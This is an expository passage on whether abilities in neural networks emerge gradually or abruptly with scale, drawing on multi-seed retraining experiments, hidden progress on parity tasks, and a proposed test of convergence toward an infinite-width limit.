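Training large models hundreds of times would be far too expensive. As a partial substitute, Zhao and colleagues took two trained Qwen 2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and retrained each model with 80 seeds. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the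 level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around that level or above. The split also appeared in the loss on the exam but not in the overall training loss. This is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because the models differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format.

In the infinite-width limit under μP, the random starting weights average out, so networks trained from different seeds on the same data in the same order should all end up alike. Networks can fall into two groups at moderate widths, but one group should disappear as width grows. If the split instead settled at, say, half and half however wide the networks became, the usual description of the limit would be missing whatever determines which group a network falls into.

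Training with many random seeds can also help explain an apparent decline with scale, which might otherwise count against the Discretization Hypothesis. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of size only because fewer networks succeeded, while the successful ones kept getting better. The experiments used the same learning rate at every width, so poor tuning could explain why fewer of the wider networks succeeded.

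### Looking for progress below the threshold

A network that fails a test might already contain part of the mechanism it needs to pass. If abilities develop by gradual refinement, researchers who look inside networks just below the scale at which they start to pass should find a weak or incomplete version of that mechanism. Finding nothing would favour a break, but only weakly, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

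Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this question in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) by training networks to compute the parity of a few secret bits in a long string. A network's error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Two results suggest that the network was not just trying combinations at random until it got lucky. A random search would have succeeded almost immediately in some runs, but none of a million trials finished much sooner than usual. Widening the network also gave diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of units searching.

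The team found that training pushes the weights on the secret bits slightly harder from the start. For one simplified network, they worked out the process exactly. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 bits and one secret bit in each group. All weights start at 1, the irrelevant ones stay there, and each relevant weight w grows according to

dw/dt = w².

The solution is w = 1/(1 − t). Within each group, the irrelevant bits add up to noise of typical size 100, so the network does little better than guessing until w is close to 100.

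| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.997 | 300 | 0.4% |

The error would barely change for nine-tenths of the time, while the weight grew tenfold. The equation describes gradient flow, so this kind of abrupt change still occurs in a continuous limit and is consistent with both views.

Weights move during any training, so their movement alone is not evidence of hidden progress. Barak and colleagues checked that their measure could distinguish a network learning the task from one trained on pure noise, and it could. Another useful test is to supply the piece that seems to be missing. Baherwani and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer a task in which each output bit was the parity of three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in separate jumps, and in the one they examined closely, two attention heads had just found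 the right three bits for one output. When the team biased the attention toward the right bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

Both experiments concern progress during training, but a small network might finish training without ever developing the mechanism. To learn the effect of size, researchers would have to look for the same partial mechanism in trained networks of several sizes. They could also try fine-tuning, but its success would not show whether the mechanism was there beforehand.

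### Following one ability toward the limit

The most direct test of the Discretization Hypothesis would track one ability as networks approach a known limit. Researchers would widen a language model under μP and deepen it under the 1/depth rule. At each size, they would retune it, train it with many seeds, and measure the ability on a continuous scale.

Suppose a model assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.60, 0.75, 0.825 and 0.8625 as its width repeatedly doubles. Each gain is half the one before, which suggests a limit of 0.90. Scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would not yet show convergence. If the ability levels off at a high value, the limiting model probably has it. If the ability rises and then fades even with the best settings, the limiting model may lack it, which could count against the hypothesis.

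No published study appears to have done this for a language ability. Vyas and colleagues came closest by showing that the scores networks give to individual hidden words converge as width grows. They suggested that infinitely wide networks might also explain induction heads and learning from examples in a prompt, but did not measure either. Bergsma and colleagues increased width and depth together under suitable rules and reported scores on seven standard tests. They used the scores to compare the efficiency of their models with that of others, but did not test whether any single ability was converging.

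Continuing a repeated sequence would be a good ability to test first. Small models can learn it, researchers already know the mechanism, and the probability of the right token is a natural continuous measure. For other abilities, a poor measure could mislead. Lubana and colleagues point out that if the right answer to a sum is 21, a score based on the error in each digit gives 22 and 11 the same score.

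Choosing how much to train each network is a harder problem. If every network gets the same amount of training, an ability might converge only because none of them trained long enough to learn the difficult part of the task. If the data grow with the model, the ability may keep improving because of the extra data. Researchers would need to run the experiment both ways and keep the mixture of text the same throughout.

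The table compares the possible outcomes with three claims: that abilities improve gradually with scale, that scale produces breaks, and the Discretization Hypothesis.

| Outcome | Gradual improvement | Breaks | Discretization Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise in ability stays equally broad in larger systems | Supports | Counts against | Fits |
| The rise keeps sharpening, and the curves cross at one point | Counts against | Supports | Fits |
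| Rescaled loss curves collapse | Fits | Fits | Supports weakly |
| Scores from many seeds form one group that shifts upward | Supports | Counts against | Fits |
| Scores form two groups whose proportions change gradually | Fits for the average, not for each network | Fits only if the split itself appears abruptly | Fits if one group disappears at large width |
| Smaller networks contain part of the mechanism | Supports weakly | Fits | Fits |
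| The ability levels off at a high value as width and depth grow | Fits | Fits | Supports |
| The ability fades in larger networks despite the best settings | Fits if the decline is gradual | Fits if the decline is abrupt | Counts against |
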